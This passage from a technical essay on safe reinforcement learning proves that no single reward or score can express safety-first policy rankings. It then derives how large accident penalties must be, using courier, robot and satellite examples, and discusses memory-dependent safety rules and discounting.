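A single reward does suffice if the safety and task rewards are equivalent, or if all policies fall on the same side of the limit. Opposite rewards are no longer an exception, as the courier example without the detour shows. Under a 5% limit, the best courier takes the shortcut exactly half the time, and taking it more or less often is worse. A single reward can't produce this ranking because its expected return has the form $c + a\,p$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the shortcut, and so can't have its only maximum at $p = 0.5$.

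Skalse and Abate also list the case in which the safest policies reach the limit exactly as an exception, because they say that no policy then meets it. By their own definition, those policies do meet it. This matters when the limit is zero risk, because the detour and staying put both meet that limit, so the detour must rank higher. Risky couriers that use the shortcut equally often must still tie, which leads to the same contradiction about $b$.

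### Not even an arbitrary score per policy

A designer could score each policy without averaging rewards. For example, a formula could combine the accident probability and the expected points however the designer likes. The threshold ranking has such a formula. A courier that breaks the 5% limit scores the negative of its accident probability, and one that meets the limit scores its expected points. The unsafe couriers then have negative scores and are ranked by safety, while the others score zero or more and are ranked by points.

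Subramani and colleagues prove that the safety-first ranking has no such formula, since no function from policies to real numbers can reproduce it. In their example environment, the agent makes two choices, the first of which determines the safety score and the second the task score. They note that the argument needs only a continuous range of safety levels with at least two task scores at each level. The courier example meets this condition.

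Suppose a function $f$ reproduces the safety-first ranking.

1. For each $p$ from 0 up to but not including 1, compare two couriers that take the shortcut with probability $p$. One otherwise stays put and the other otherwise takes the detour. They are equally safe and the second earns more, so $f$ gives it a higher number. The two numbers are the ends of an interval $I_p$ of positive length.
2. If $p$ is smaller than $p'$, both couriers in the first pair are safer than both in the second. The whole of $I_p$ must therefore lie above the whole of $I_{p'}$, and no two intervals overlap.
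3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction, that is, a ratio of two whole numbers. Choose one from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, each $p$ gets a different fraction.
4. There aren't enough fractions for this. A single endless list can contain all of them, for example in order of the size of the numerator plus the denominator. No list can contain every number between 0 and 1, because a number that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second entry in its second, and so on, is always missing.

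The proof assumes only that $f$ gives each policy a real number. It therefore also covers history-based rewards, because their expected return is a real number, and formulas with sudden jumps. Allowing policies that depend on the whole history doesn't change the result, since the ranking would still have to order the policies in the proof.

### When the obstacle disappears

The safety-first ranking faces two separate obstacles: it has too many levels of safety to fit on the number line, and expected return is linear. Suppose the courier could use only rational probabilities. Its policies could then be put in a list, and one suitable $f$ would give each policy the sum of $1/2^n$ over the list positions $n$ of the policies it beats. No reward would reproduce the ranking even then, because the argument about $b$ requires only probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

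Both obstacles disappear if there are finitely many policies. Numbering the policies from worst to best gives a suitable $f$, and a finite penalty gives a suitable reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reward hacking, correcting an earlier version. For any reward and any finite set of policies whose occupancy measures don't all lie on one line, there is another non-trivial reward that forms an unhackable pair with the first but isn't equivalent to it. For the courier's three deterministic policies, the safety reward forms such a pair with the task reward with a penalty of 100. The penalized task reward never reverses the safety reward's ranking of two policies, but it ranks the detour and staying put differently, while the safety reward ties them.

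The same distinction appears in robot motion planning. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) states that no utility function represents a lexicographic ordering of costs that vary continuously, but that one exists if the costs are whole numbers. For example, if a path has $m$ safety violations and a lower-priority cost of $n$, the single cost $m + n/(n+1)$ orders the paths correctly. The second term is always below 1, so it can't outweigh a difference of one safety violation, whereas continuous safety scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

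*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) divides each rule's violation into a finite number of steps and gives each rule its own block of binary digits in a single cost. Suppose safety violations range from 0 to 3 and comfort violations from 0 to 7. Comfort takes the last three binary digits, so the combined cost is 8 times the safety violation plus the comfort violation. One step of safety violation adds 8 to the cost, more than the largest possible comfort violation.

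This method orders individual trajectories. A planner that averaged the same cost over chance events would again trade safety for comfort, because a 10% chance of one step of safety violation has an average cost of only 0.8, less than the cost of one step of comfort violation.

Computers store probabilities to a limited number of digits, so in practice an agent has finitely many policies. In principle, a large enough accident penalty can then produce the required ranking, but the penalty may be too large to work in practice. If the courier's probabilities come in steps of one in a million, the penalty must exceed 60 million. With sixteen decimal places, it must be about $6 \times 10^{17}$. At that size, ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds away the 6 points for a detour when it adds them to the penalty.

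### What can express the ranking, and at what cost

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another only if it can produce every ranking the other can in every finite environment, and they determine whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs. Thirteen of the 17 give each policy a single real number, so by the interval proof none of them can express safety-first rankings. The other four directly order policies, their occupancy measures, the probability distributions over histories they produce, or their lists of expected returns. The last three of these are equally expressive.

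The table shows how the main kinds compare.

| How the designer specifies the objective | Safety-first ranking | Threshold ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return of one Markov reward | No | No |
| Average of any score for whole histories | No | No |
| Any formula applied to several expected returns | No | Yes |
| Any number for each policy | No | Yes |
| Any rule for comparing lists of expected returns | Yes | Yes |

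The second and third rows differ in whether the formula is applied before or after averaging. If it is applied to each history, the result is an average, so it changes in proportion to the chance of an accident. If it is applied to the averages, the designer can set a limit and ignore any improvement beyond it. Subramani and colleagues give the example of an objective that is met once a favoured history has a probability of at least one half. Averaging history scores can't express this objective, because an even mixture of the favoured history and a worse alternative must rank as high as the favoured history alone, but its average score would be lower.

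Matching the full expressive power of the last row in every environment may require one reward for each possible step, which is 1,600 rewards for 20 states and four actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can optimise such objectives efficiently. But a safety-first ranking needs only two rewards and a simple rule, and algorithms for it already exist.

The main drawback is that the designer can't use standard tools that maximise one number. Skalse and Abate suggest a general method for objectives with a differentiable formula, in which the learner repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises the formula's value fastest. Safety-first rankings have no exact formula to differentiate, so the designer must either approximate the ranking with a weighted sum, which requires some knowledge of how large the returns can get, or optimise the rewards one at a time.

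*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) takes the second approach for route planning under uncertainty. For each objective in turn, its algorithm keeps the best actions and any others within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of them. This treats nearly equal actions as equal, but it weakens the priority. An agent that gives up $\varepsilon$ at each of 100 steps can give up to $100\varepsilon$ in total.

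### Does the ranking below the top matter?

A designer who cares only about the top policy can ignore most of these results because of a classical fact used in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025). Expected returns in a finite environment form a shape with flat sides and corners, so if no policy improves on a given one in some respect without being worse in another, some set of positive weights makes the given policy optimal. The top policy in a safety-first ranking always meets this condition. For the courier, any penalty above 30 makes the detour the only optimal policy.

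This helps less with the threshold ranking, because its best policy may have to randomise. For the courier under a 5% limit, the coin flip between the two routes is optimal only if the penalty is exactly 30, and at that penalty always taking the shortcut is also optimal.

Abel and Ho give another reason not to judge rewards only by what they can express. Historically, Markov rewards have appealed to researchers less for their expressiveness than because they suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by combining solutions to shorter ones. A reward that misorders a few policies but lets the agent find the best one may be more useful than an exact specification that nobody can optimise.

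But a safe optimal policy protects the public only if the agent follows it. With a penalty of 50, the detour earns 6 points, the shortcut 4 and staying put 0. An agent that hasn't yet discovered the detour will learn to take the shortcut and have an accident on one trip in ten. The same happens if roadworks close the detour. In both cases, the agent's behaviour depends on whether the shortcut ranks above staying put.

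A penalty above 90 corrects that order, because the shortcut then scores below staying put. A larger penalty also makes nearly optimal couriers safer. A courier that scores within 1 point of the optimum can have an accident risk of up to 5% if the penalty is 50, but only about 0.1% if it is 1,000. The designer can therefore get much of the benefit of a full ranking without one, if training ends close enough to the optimum. A larger penalty makes this harder, because it also widens the range of scores. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, always taking the shortcut scores −91.

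The impossibility proofs therefore refute the claim that a reward can give safety strict priority when ranking every policy, but they are weak evidence that a particular trained agent will be dangerous. For a designer who can accept a small difference in risk, the largest difference in risk that the reward misorders is more informative, and the bound $D/C$ estimates it.

That estimate depends on how much the agent can earn over a whole run. The courier's task scores differ by at most 9 points because it makes a single trip. If it works indefinitely for up to 10 points a trip, with a discount of 0.99, its returns can differ by up to 1,000. A penalty of 1,000 then doesn't guarantee the right order for any two policies. To guarantee the right order whenever discounted accident risks differ by more than one percentage point, the designer needs a penalty of 100,000.

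## Proofs by construction: how large a penalty must be

No finite penalty ranks all of a randomising courier's policies in safety-first order. But in every finite environment, some finite penalty puts the right policies at the top, and the proof gives a size that is guaranteed to be enough.

### The gap argument

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. They are the corners of the region of possible occupancy measures, and every other point in the region is a mixture of corners. The argument needs two numbers:

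- $T$ is the difference between the highest and the lowest task return of any policy.
- $g$ is the smallest difference in safety score between the safest corners and any corner that is less safe.

Suppose the designer adds $w$ times the safety reward to the task reward. If $w > T/g$, the policies with the highest expected return are exactly those at the top of the safety-first ranking.

1. The corners form a finite list, so the earlier argument for finite lists applies: a less safe corner loses more on safety than it can gain on the task, and scores below every safest corner.
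2. The expected return of a mixture is the average of the returns of its corners. A policy is therefore optimal only if it mixes corners with the highest return, and by step 1 these are all among the safest.
3. The safest corners have the same safety score, so the task return decides between them.

Operations researchers had the same idea decades ago. *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) is about weighted sums that give the same answer as optimising several objectives in order of priority.

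The argument covers random policies, even though their safety scores can come arbitrarily close to the best one. If a courier takes the shortcut instead of the detour on a fraction $p$ of its trips, the extra points and the extra risk both shrink in proportion to $p$, so a smaller $p$ doesn't require a larger penalty. The impossibility proof compared this courier with one that never leaves the depot, and a penalty can rank those two in the wrong order without changing which policy is optimal.

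### A safer shortcut needs a larger penalty

For the courier, $T = 9$ and $g = 0.1$, so a penalty above 90 is sure to work. The exact threshold of 30 is lower because the general bound also covers cases where the safest policies earn the least, whereas the detour earns 6 points. For each less safe corner, we can divide its task gain over the best of the safest policies by its extra accident risk. The largest result is the exact threshold. The courier has only one such corner, the shortcut, which gives $(9 - 6)/0.1 = 30$.

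Now suppose the shortcut's accident risk is 0.1% instead of 10%. The shortcut then averages 9.99 points, and the threshold rises to $(9.99 - 6)/0.001 = 3{,}990$. The penalty must be larger because the agent now gives up more points for each accident it avoids.

In general, if the shortcut has an accident risk of $\varepsilon$, the penalty must exceed $4/\varepsilon - 10$. No single penalty is therefore large enough for every possible town. A penalty of one million, for example, is too small in any town where the risk is below about four in a million.

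Besanson (2026) uses this argument in *SARC* to propose that the actions of AI agents using software tools be checked before execution. In the example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns $G$ but breaks a rule with probability $\varepsilon$, at a penalty of $M$. As in the earlier break-even calculation for harm and inaction, the agent prefers the risky action whenever $\varepsilon < G/(G + M)$. Besanson concludes that in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee that the agent obeys the rule.

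That conclusion depends on whether the penalty or the probability of harm is fixed first. The example fixes the penalty, then chooses a probability of harm small enough that the risky action is still optimal. If the probability is fixed first, any penalty above $G(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ makes the safe action optimal. The example therefore shows that a designer needs a lower limit on the probability of harm to set the penalty, not that every penalty fails in a single environment. A check that blocks risky actions doesn't need that limit, but it must identify which actions are risky.

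Even in a known environment, $g$ can be tiny. If an accident requires twenty independent fair coin flips to all go the wrong way, its probability is about one in a million, and $T/g$ is about a million times $T$. Each extra coin flip doubles $T/g$.

### The best unsafe run against the worst safe one

Calculating $g$ exactly may require knowing the risk of every deterministic policy. If nothing in the environment is random, a designer can manage with much less information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) compares the best run that ends in harm with the worst run that never does.

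The engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a collision. A state is irrecoverable if harm hasn't happened yet but nothing can now prevent it, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. An action is unsafe if it leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state.

Suppose harm follows an unsafe action within $H$ steps, whatever the agent does in between. Each ordinary step gives a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Once harm occurs, the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and receives $-C$ at every step.

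1. At best, an unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. This is worth
$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$
2. At worst, a safe action allows the agent to earn $r_{\min}$ forever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The safe action is better whenever the first amount is below the second. Rearranging gives
$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

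With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 for $H = 10$ and 6.5 for $H = 200$. These numbers are small because the agent receives the penalty at every step after the harm. A single penalty at the moment of harm would have to exceed about 11 points for $H = 10$ and 646 for $H = 200$.

Thomas and colleagues start counting $H$ one step later, when the agent is already in the irrecoverable state, so their version of the formula needs $H+1$ in place of $H$. For $H = 10$, this raises the bound from 0.106 to 0.117.

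The bound is another case of $T/g$. The range of returns is $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, and an unsafe action leads to at least $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps in the unsafe state. Dividing the range by this number of steps gives the first term of the bound. The second term is there because the agent also stops receiving reward after harm, so it loses up to $r_{\max}$ per step in addition to the penalty.

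The comparison begins when the agent takes the unsafe action, not at the start of the run. The delay before that action discounts the penalty and any gain from the action by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how large the penalty must be. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 1,000 steps away has only 0.004% of its full weight at the start of the run, which makes the gap measured from there tiny but doesn't change which choice is better. The same penalty therefore works in every deterministic environment with the same reward limits, discount and $H$.

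### What changes when outcomes are random

If outcomes are random, an unsafe action may cause no harm, and a safe one may carry some risk. Suppose that the unsafe action leads to harm within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, and that the agent can keep the total risk after the safe action down to $p$. The same comparison then gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1 - q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p}, \qquad \text{provided that } p < q\gamma^H.$$

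The table applies this to rewards between 0 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$.

| Risk after the unsafe action ($q$) | Risk after the safe action ($p$) | Penalty per step must exceed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 0% | 110 |
| 10% | 9% | 2,100 |

The last row needs the largest penalty because the two actions are almost equally risky. Discounting increases the required penalty further, since the harm from the unsafe action may come ten steps later than the harm from the safe one.

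Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments that reaches the same formula, but they use a single cut-off, calling an action unsafe if its risk is at least $p$ and safe otherwise. They note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, which makes the denominator $q\gamma^H - p$ negative, so the formula doesn't give a usable penalty. The argument works only if there is a gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions.

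The agent may also have to learn how its environment works. Thomas and colleagues prove a result for a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, which always includes the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If some action is still worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ on this pessimistic estimate, the agent's choice is safe, because no unsafe action is worth that much. In unfamiliar situations the set may be so large that no action reaches this threshold. Pessimism seemed to hinder exploration, so their practical algorithm averages the predictions of several models instead of using the worst one, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

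### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics. They call a state viable if the agent can avoid failure forever from there. A value function gives the best return available from each state. They call it safe if, from every viable state, every policy that achieves these returns avoids failure and earns as much as any failure-free policy can. They prove that a large enough penalty for failure produces a safe value function, provided that failure comes within a fixed time once it is unavoidable.

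Their penalty is a single payment at the moment of failure. Let $F$ be the longest possible time to failure from a state that isn't viable, and let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any viable state. In terms of the overall reward limits, it is enough that

$$C > \frac{1}{\gamma^F}\left[r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{F+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

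The first two terms bound the reward the agent can gain before it fails. The third is the reward it gives up by leaving the safe region. Thomas and colleagues use the worst-case value for that amount, while this formula uses what a safe agent can actually earn.

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $F = 200$, the penalty must exceed about 655 if $V_{\min} = 0$, but only about 282 if a safe agent can always earn at least 50 points ($V_{\min} = 50$). If failure takes at most 10 steps and $V_{\min} = 50$, no penalty is needed, because the agent can gain no more than about 11.5 points on the way to failure.

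Massiani and colleagues illustrate the role of time with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, five units away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling and breaks when it lands. With a discount that reduces rewards by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) per unit of time, a fall lasting 1 unit requires a penalty of about 4.4. A fall lasting 5 units requires about 295, because the later penalty is discounted more heavily. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, which here means applying the penalty as the robot leaves the shelf.

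Discounting future rewards less doesn't always lower the threshold. With no discounting, the robot loses 5 points on the way to the far end, while the 1-unit fall gains it 1 point before the penalty. The penalty must therefore exceed 6, up from 4.4 above.

The task reward also affects the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount of 0.6 per step:

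- With 1 point for staying at the exact target position and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough.
- With 1 point whenever the satellite was near the target altitude, at any speed, it needed a penalty of 111.
- With a charge for high speed and for using the thruster, it needed 136.

In the second case, a satellite can collect points as it passes the target while moving too fast to avoid failure. The discount factor is 0.6, so no run can earn more than $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$ points in total. The penalty has to be over forty times that because it comes late, and a penalty seven steps away has only 2.8% of its full weight. Adding rewards for good behaviour inside the viable region, or negative rewards outside it, never raises the minimum penalty needed.

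The time limit on failure is a significant restriction. A pencil balanced almost upright on its point takes longer to fall the closer it is to vertical, so no single $F$ covers every starting position. Massiani and colleagues note that smooth models of motion generally have this problem. They also leave the case of random dynamics open, and expect penalties to harm performance if no policy can rule out failure.

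### The Minmax penalty

A designer may not know the task in advance. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as possible for every task reward within given limits. They study runs without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe final state, and they use two properties of the environment:

- The diameter $N$ is the longest expected time to reach a final state, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that are sure to reach one.
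- The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most. The smallest of these differences is $\kappa$.

They replace the reward for reaching an unsafe state with something lower than both $R_{\min}$ and

$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{N}{\kappa}.$$

They call the lower of these two numbers the Minmax penalty. The proof reuses the gap argument, with $\kappa$ in place of $g$. On the way to a final state, a policy earns between $R_{\min}N$ and $R_{\max}N$ on average, so the range of returns is at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})N$. The interval from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$ must include 0 because the agent earns 0 per step after the run ends.

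In the paper's simplest example, each step costs 1 point, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. Without randomness, $N = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, so the penalty must exceed 2. This threshold is exact, since with a smaller penalty the agent would end the run in the unsafe state to avoid the second step. As outcomes become more random, the effects of the two actions become more alike, so $\kappa$ approaches 0 and the required penalty grows without limit.

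$\kappa$ should be redefined as the smallest non-zero difference in safety, which is all the proof needs. The current definition makes $\kappa$ zero for the courier, because taking the detour and staying put are equally safe, and the formula is then meaningless. The courier's smallest non-zero difference is 0.1, so with task rewards between 0 and 10 and a single step, the penalty must exceed 100.

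Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task. The courier example is a counterexample, because a penalty of 50 already makes the detour optimal. A penalty above 90 is enough even with the least favourable task rewards within the limits, which give 10 points for a delivery by the shortcut and nothing for anything else. So the Minmax penalty is sufficient, but it isn't always the smallest that works.

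Since $N$ and $\kappa$ are hard to measure, their algorithm estimates the penalty during training. It records the highest and lowest values that the agent has assigned to any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use the same difference and point out that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

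This estimate leaves out the division by $\kappa$, which is harmless only in deterministic environments. In random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on accidents to lower the agent's value estimates and so raise the penalty. That isn't enough for the courier. With accurate estimates, the highest value is 10 and the lowest is 0, so the penalty is 10 and the shortcut averages 8 points, still more than the detour. The rule may work well in practice where unsafe behaviour is nearly certain to cause harm, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it when harm is unlikely.

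### Task rewards without a limit

All these bounds grow with the task rewards. If the courier's owner raises every payment tenfold, the threshold rises from 30 to 300, and a penalty of 100 is no longer sufficient. If the task rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is guaranteed to be large enough.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) simulates an agent that can either bring water to thirsty people or continue its own task. The agent earns 3 points for bringing water and loses $c$ points for neglecting someone, so it prefers neglect when its own task earns more than $3 + c$ points. A penalty of 100 therefore fails when the task earns more than 103 points, and a penalty of 1,000 fails when it earns more than 1,003.

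Balogh also proves the converse. If the agent's value for every action lies between $-M$ and $M$, a penalty on forbidden actions works exactly when it exceeds $2M$. This threshold is again $T/g$, where the range $T$ is $2M$ and the gap $g$ is 1 because a forbidden action always incurs the penalty.

One of Balogh's alternatives works even when values are unbounded. Let $\sigma$ be an increasing function that maps every real number to a number between 0 and 1. An action with value $v$ scores $1 + \sigma(v)$ if it is permitted and $\sigma(v)$ if it is forbidden. Every permitted action then scores higher than every forbidden one, and the permitted actions keep their order. The agent applies this formula after calculating each action's expected value and never averages the compressed scores over chance events, so the formula isn't a reward function. Someone also has to decide beforehand which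 actions are permitted.

An infinite penalty can be set without knowing the limit on task rewards, but it gives every policy that carries any risk of incurring it the same value, minus infinity. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which concerns training language models to reason within a limit on their worst-case cost, lets the penalty grow without bound. In the limit, an optimal policy with a finite value has no chance of incurring the penalty. Such a policy exists only if the penalty can be avoided entirely. Otherwise every policy is worth minus infinity.

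The paper treats that case as a requirement that no method could meet, but a designer would still want the agent to choose the least risky option. Suppose a courier must choose between a route with a 1% accident risk that earns 6 points for a delivery and one with a 10% risk that earns 10. With any finite accident penalty above 34 points, the courier chooses the first route, because the second earns 3.06 more points on average before the penalty but adds 9 percentage points of risk (3.06 / 0.09 = 34).

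### The cost of a very large penalty

The theorems set no upper limit on the penalty, but they assume that the agent finds the exact optimum. An agent that learns from samples has to estimate the optimum, and the size of the penalty affects how well it can, so an enormous penalty may not be the safe choice.

Suppose the shortcut has an accident risk of 0.1% and a learning courier still tries it on 1% of trips, so it has an accident once in 100,000 trips. With a penalty of 4,000, just above the threshold, these accidents add a standard deviation of about 13 points to the score of a trip. With a penalty of 80,000, they add about 250 points, and the learner needs thousands of trips instead of dozens to detect the 6-point difference between taking the detour and staying put.

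Large penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose a courier can't yet tell the two routes apart and takes each half the time when it leaves the depot. With the original 10% risk on the shortcut, leaving earns 7.5 points on average before any penalty, with a 5% chance of an accident. If the penalty is 100, leaving is still worth 2.5 points, so the courier keeps going out and can discover that the detour is safe. If the penalty is 1,000, leaving is worth −42.5 points and the courier may learn to stay at the depot, which makes the optimal policy harder to find even though it is the same under both penalties.

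Training results agree with this. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty by hand, larger values led to fewer safety violations but slower learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that penalties larger than necessary lengthened training. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can also add noise to the learning signal and make behaviour overly conservative.

A penalty barely above the threshold is also unsafe if the learning method encourages random choices. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. With a bonus of standard size, the courier's optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the action's expected return. At a penalty of 31, the detour has an expected return of 6 points and the shortcut 5.9, so the courier still takes the shortcut about 47% of the time. At a penalty of 100 this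 falls to 0.09%, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the theory of safe value functions to such agents and proves that a large enough penalty brings them within any chosen tolerance of safety, though not to exact safety.

The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. *CSPO* notes that a smooth penalty, such as one that grows with the square of the excess risk, usually becomes exact only as its weight goes to infinity. If the courier's risk limit is zero and its penalty is $\rho$ times the square of its accident risk, then taking the shortcut with probability $p$ instead of the detour changes its score by

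$$3p - \rho\,(0.1p)^2.$$

For $\rho$ above 150, this is largest at $p = 150/\rho$. The courier takes the shortcut 15% of the time when $\rho = 1{,}000$ and 0.015% of the time when $\rho$ is a million. It never stops completely, because for small $p$ the squared risk shrinks faster than the gain. A fixed penalty per accident can make it stop completely.

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Designers rarely know how large that is, so some algorithms start with a moderate penalty and adjust it during training. The proofs also rely on a larger penalty lowering the value of unsafe states without changing the value of safe ones. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate both, so a larger penalty can distort its estimates for safe states too. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

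## Safety requirements that need memory or concern what the agent could have done

The penalties in the last section apply to unsafe states, such as a collision. Some safety rules depend on which states the agent has already visited, so no single state is unsafe by itself. A hospital robot, for example, may enter the kitchen and the isolation ward, but it must never enter the kitchen after the ward, because it could carry an infection to the food.

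### A rule about the order of events

Suppose the robot starts every trip in the same corridor and returns there afterwards, and its state doesn't record earlier trips. A Markov reward then gives some fixed number $k$ for each kitchen trip and $w$ for each ward trip. If a round trip counts as one step, three routines earn the following:

| Routine | Return | Keeps the rule |
|---|---:|---|
| Always the kitchen | $k/(1-\gamma)$ | Yes |
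| Always the ward | $w/(1-\gamma)$ | Yes |
| The ward once, then always the kitchen | $w + \gamma k/(1-\gamma)$ | No |

The first routine ranks above the third only if $k > w$, and the second ranks above the third only if $w > k$. These conditions contradict each other, as in the two-key example, so no Markov reward can rank both safe routines above the unsafe one. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip will also eventually break the rule, but its expected return is halfway between those of the two safe routines, so it never ranks below both.

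As with the opened parcel, it is enough to add one fact to the state, in this case whether the robot has been in the ward. The reward function can then give −1 for entering the kitchen after a ward visit, so every safe routine earns 0 and every unsafe one earns less. The robot's policy can also use this fact. If emergencies sometimes call the robot to the ward, a robot without memory can never serve the kitchen safely, while one with memory can serve it until the first emergency.

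Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, apply this construction to a large class of rules. Each state carries labels, such as "ward" or "kitchen". A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps, so that some finite sequence of labels, a bad prefix, breaks the rule whatever happens next. The kitchen rule qualifies. "Deliver every meal eventually" doesn't, because a missing meal might still arrive. Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols such as $\Box$ ("always") and $\Diamond$ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The kitchen rule becomes

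$$\Box(\text{ward} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\text{kitchen}).$$

For every safety property in this logic, a finite automaton can detect the bad prefixes. It has a finite set of memory states and a rule for moving between them as labels arrive. The kitchen rule needs three states: clean, exposed and violated. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards as it moves.

Pairing each state of the environment with each state of the automaton produces a larger MDP, called the product MDP. The robot moves through the environment with the same probabilities, and the automaton changes state according to the labels. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of ever reaching a pair marked "violated". These pairs are ordinary unsafe states of the product MDP, so the results on penalties apply to them.

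Memory makes the learning problem larger. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules requires a submarine in a video game to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton that tracks this rule has 31 states, so the product MDP can be 31 times as large as the original. Some rules need unlimited memory. If a robot must never hand out more doses than it has collected, it has to keep a count that can grow without limit, unless there is a limit on how many doses it can carry.

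An agent that can't observe its full state needs memory even for simple rules. No algorithm can decide in every such environment whether some policy stays safe with a probability above a given level. But Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any policy exceeds that level, one with finite memory does too. They first show that a run that stays safe forever will, with probability 1, reach a point from which the agent can guarantee safety. The agent can therefore follow the original policy until a fixed deadline, late enough that it has probably reached such a point, and then switch to a finite-memory policy that keeps it safe.

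### When late harm hardly counts

As in the lexicographic case, discounting can make a reward rank a riskier policy above a safer one, even if the state records everything relevant. If the only reward is −1 for a violation at time $T$, a policy's expected return is $-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$.

Compare two robots. The first takes a single 2% risk at its first step and is perfectly safe afterwards. The second has a one-in-10,000 chance of a violation at every step, forever, so it is certain to break the rule eventually. With a risk of $h$ per step, its expected discounted harm is

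$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t h(1-h)^t = \frac{h}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | Robot with one 2% risk | Robot certain to fail eventually |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.99999 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward ranks the second robot as safer. A larger penalty doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies both numbers by the same factor. The gap argument in the last section therefore guarantees the policy with the least discounted harm, which may not be the one with the lowest probability of harm.

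The discounted figure is right if the robot actually has a 1% chance of retiring after each step, because 0.0099 is then the probability that the second robot breaks the rule before it retires. But designers usually choose the discount to make learning easier. If both robots work for exactly 1,000 steps, the second has a 9.5% chance of breaking the rule and the first still has a 2% chance.

Chakraborty and colleagues need discounted rewards because their planning software accepts nothing else. They give −1 on reaching an unsafe state and show that, for any fixed policy $\pi$,

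$$\Pr(\pi \text{ stays safe}) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\bigl(1 + J_\gamma(\pi)\bigr),$$

where $J_\gamma(\pi)$ is the expected return with discount $\gamma$. From this, they conclude that some discount below 1 is accurate enough for any chosen tolerance. As they state it, one discount works for every policy, which is too strong. Suppose an agent can either wait or cause harm. A policy that waits $N$ steps and then causes harm is certain to be unsafe, but its expected return is only $-\gamma^N$, which is as close to 0 as we like if $N$ is large enough. A single discount does work for any finite set of policies, such as the deterministic stationary policies of a finite MDP.

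This error can't lead their method to approve an unsafe policy, because a separate program calculates each policy's true probability of safety before the method accepts it. The check matters in practice because they run the planner with a discount of 0.95, at which harm 100 steps away has 0.6% of its full weight.

### Discounting only after the violation

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, are Goodall and Belardinelli's source for a repair called eventual discounting. In the safety version, the agent pays a cost of 1 for every step in a violated state. The discount is 1 while the run is safe and drops to some $\gamma < 1$ only after a violation. A run that breaks the rule then has a total cost of

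$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

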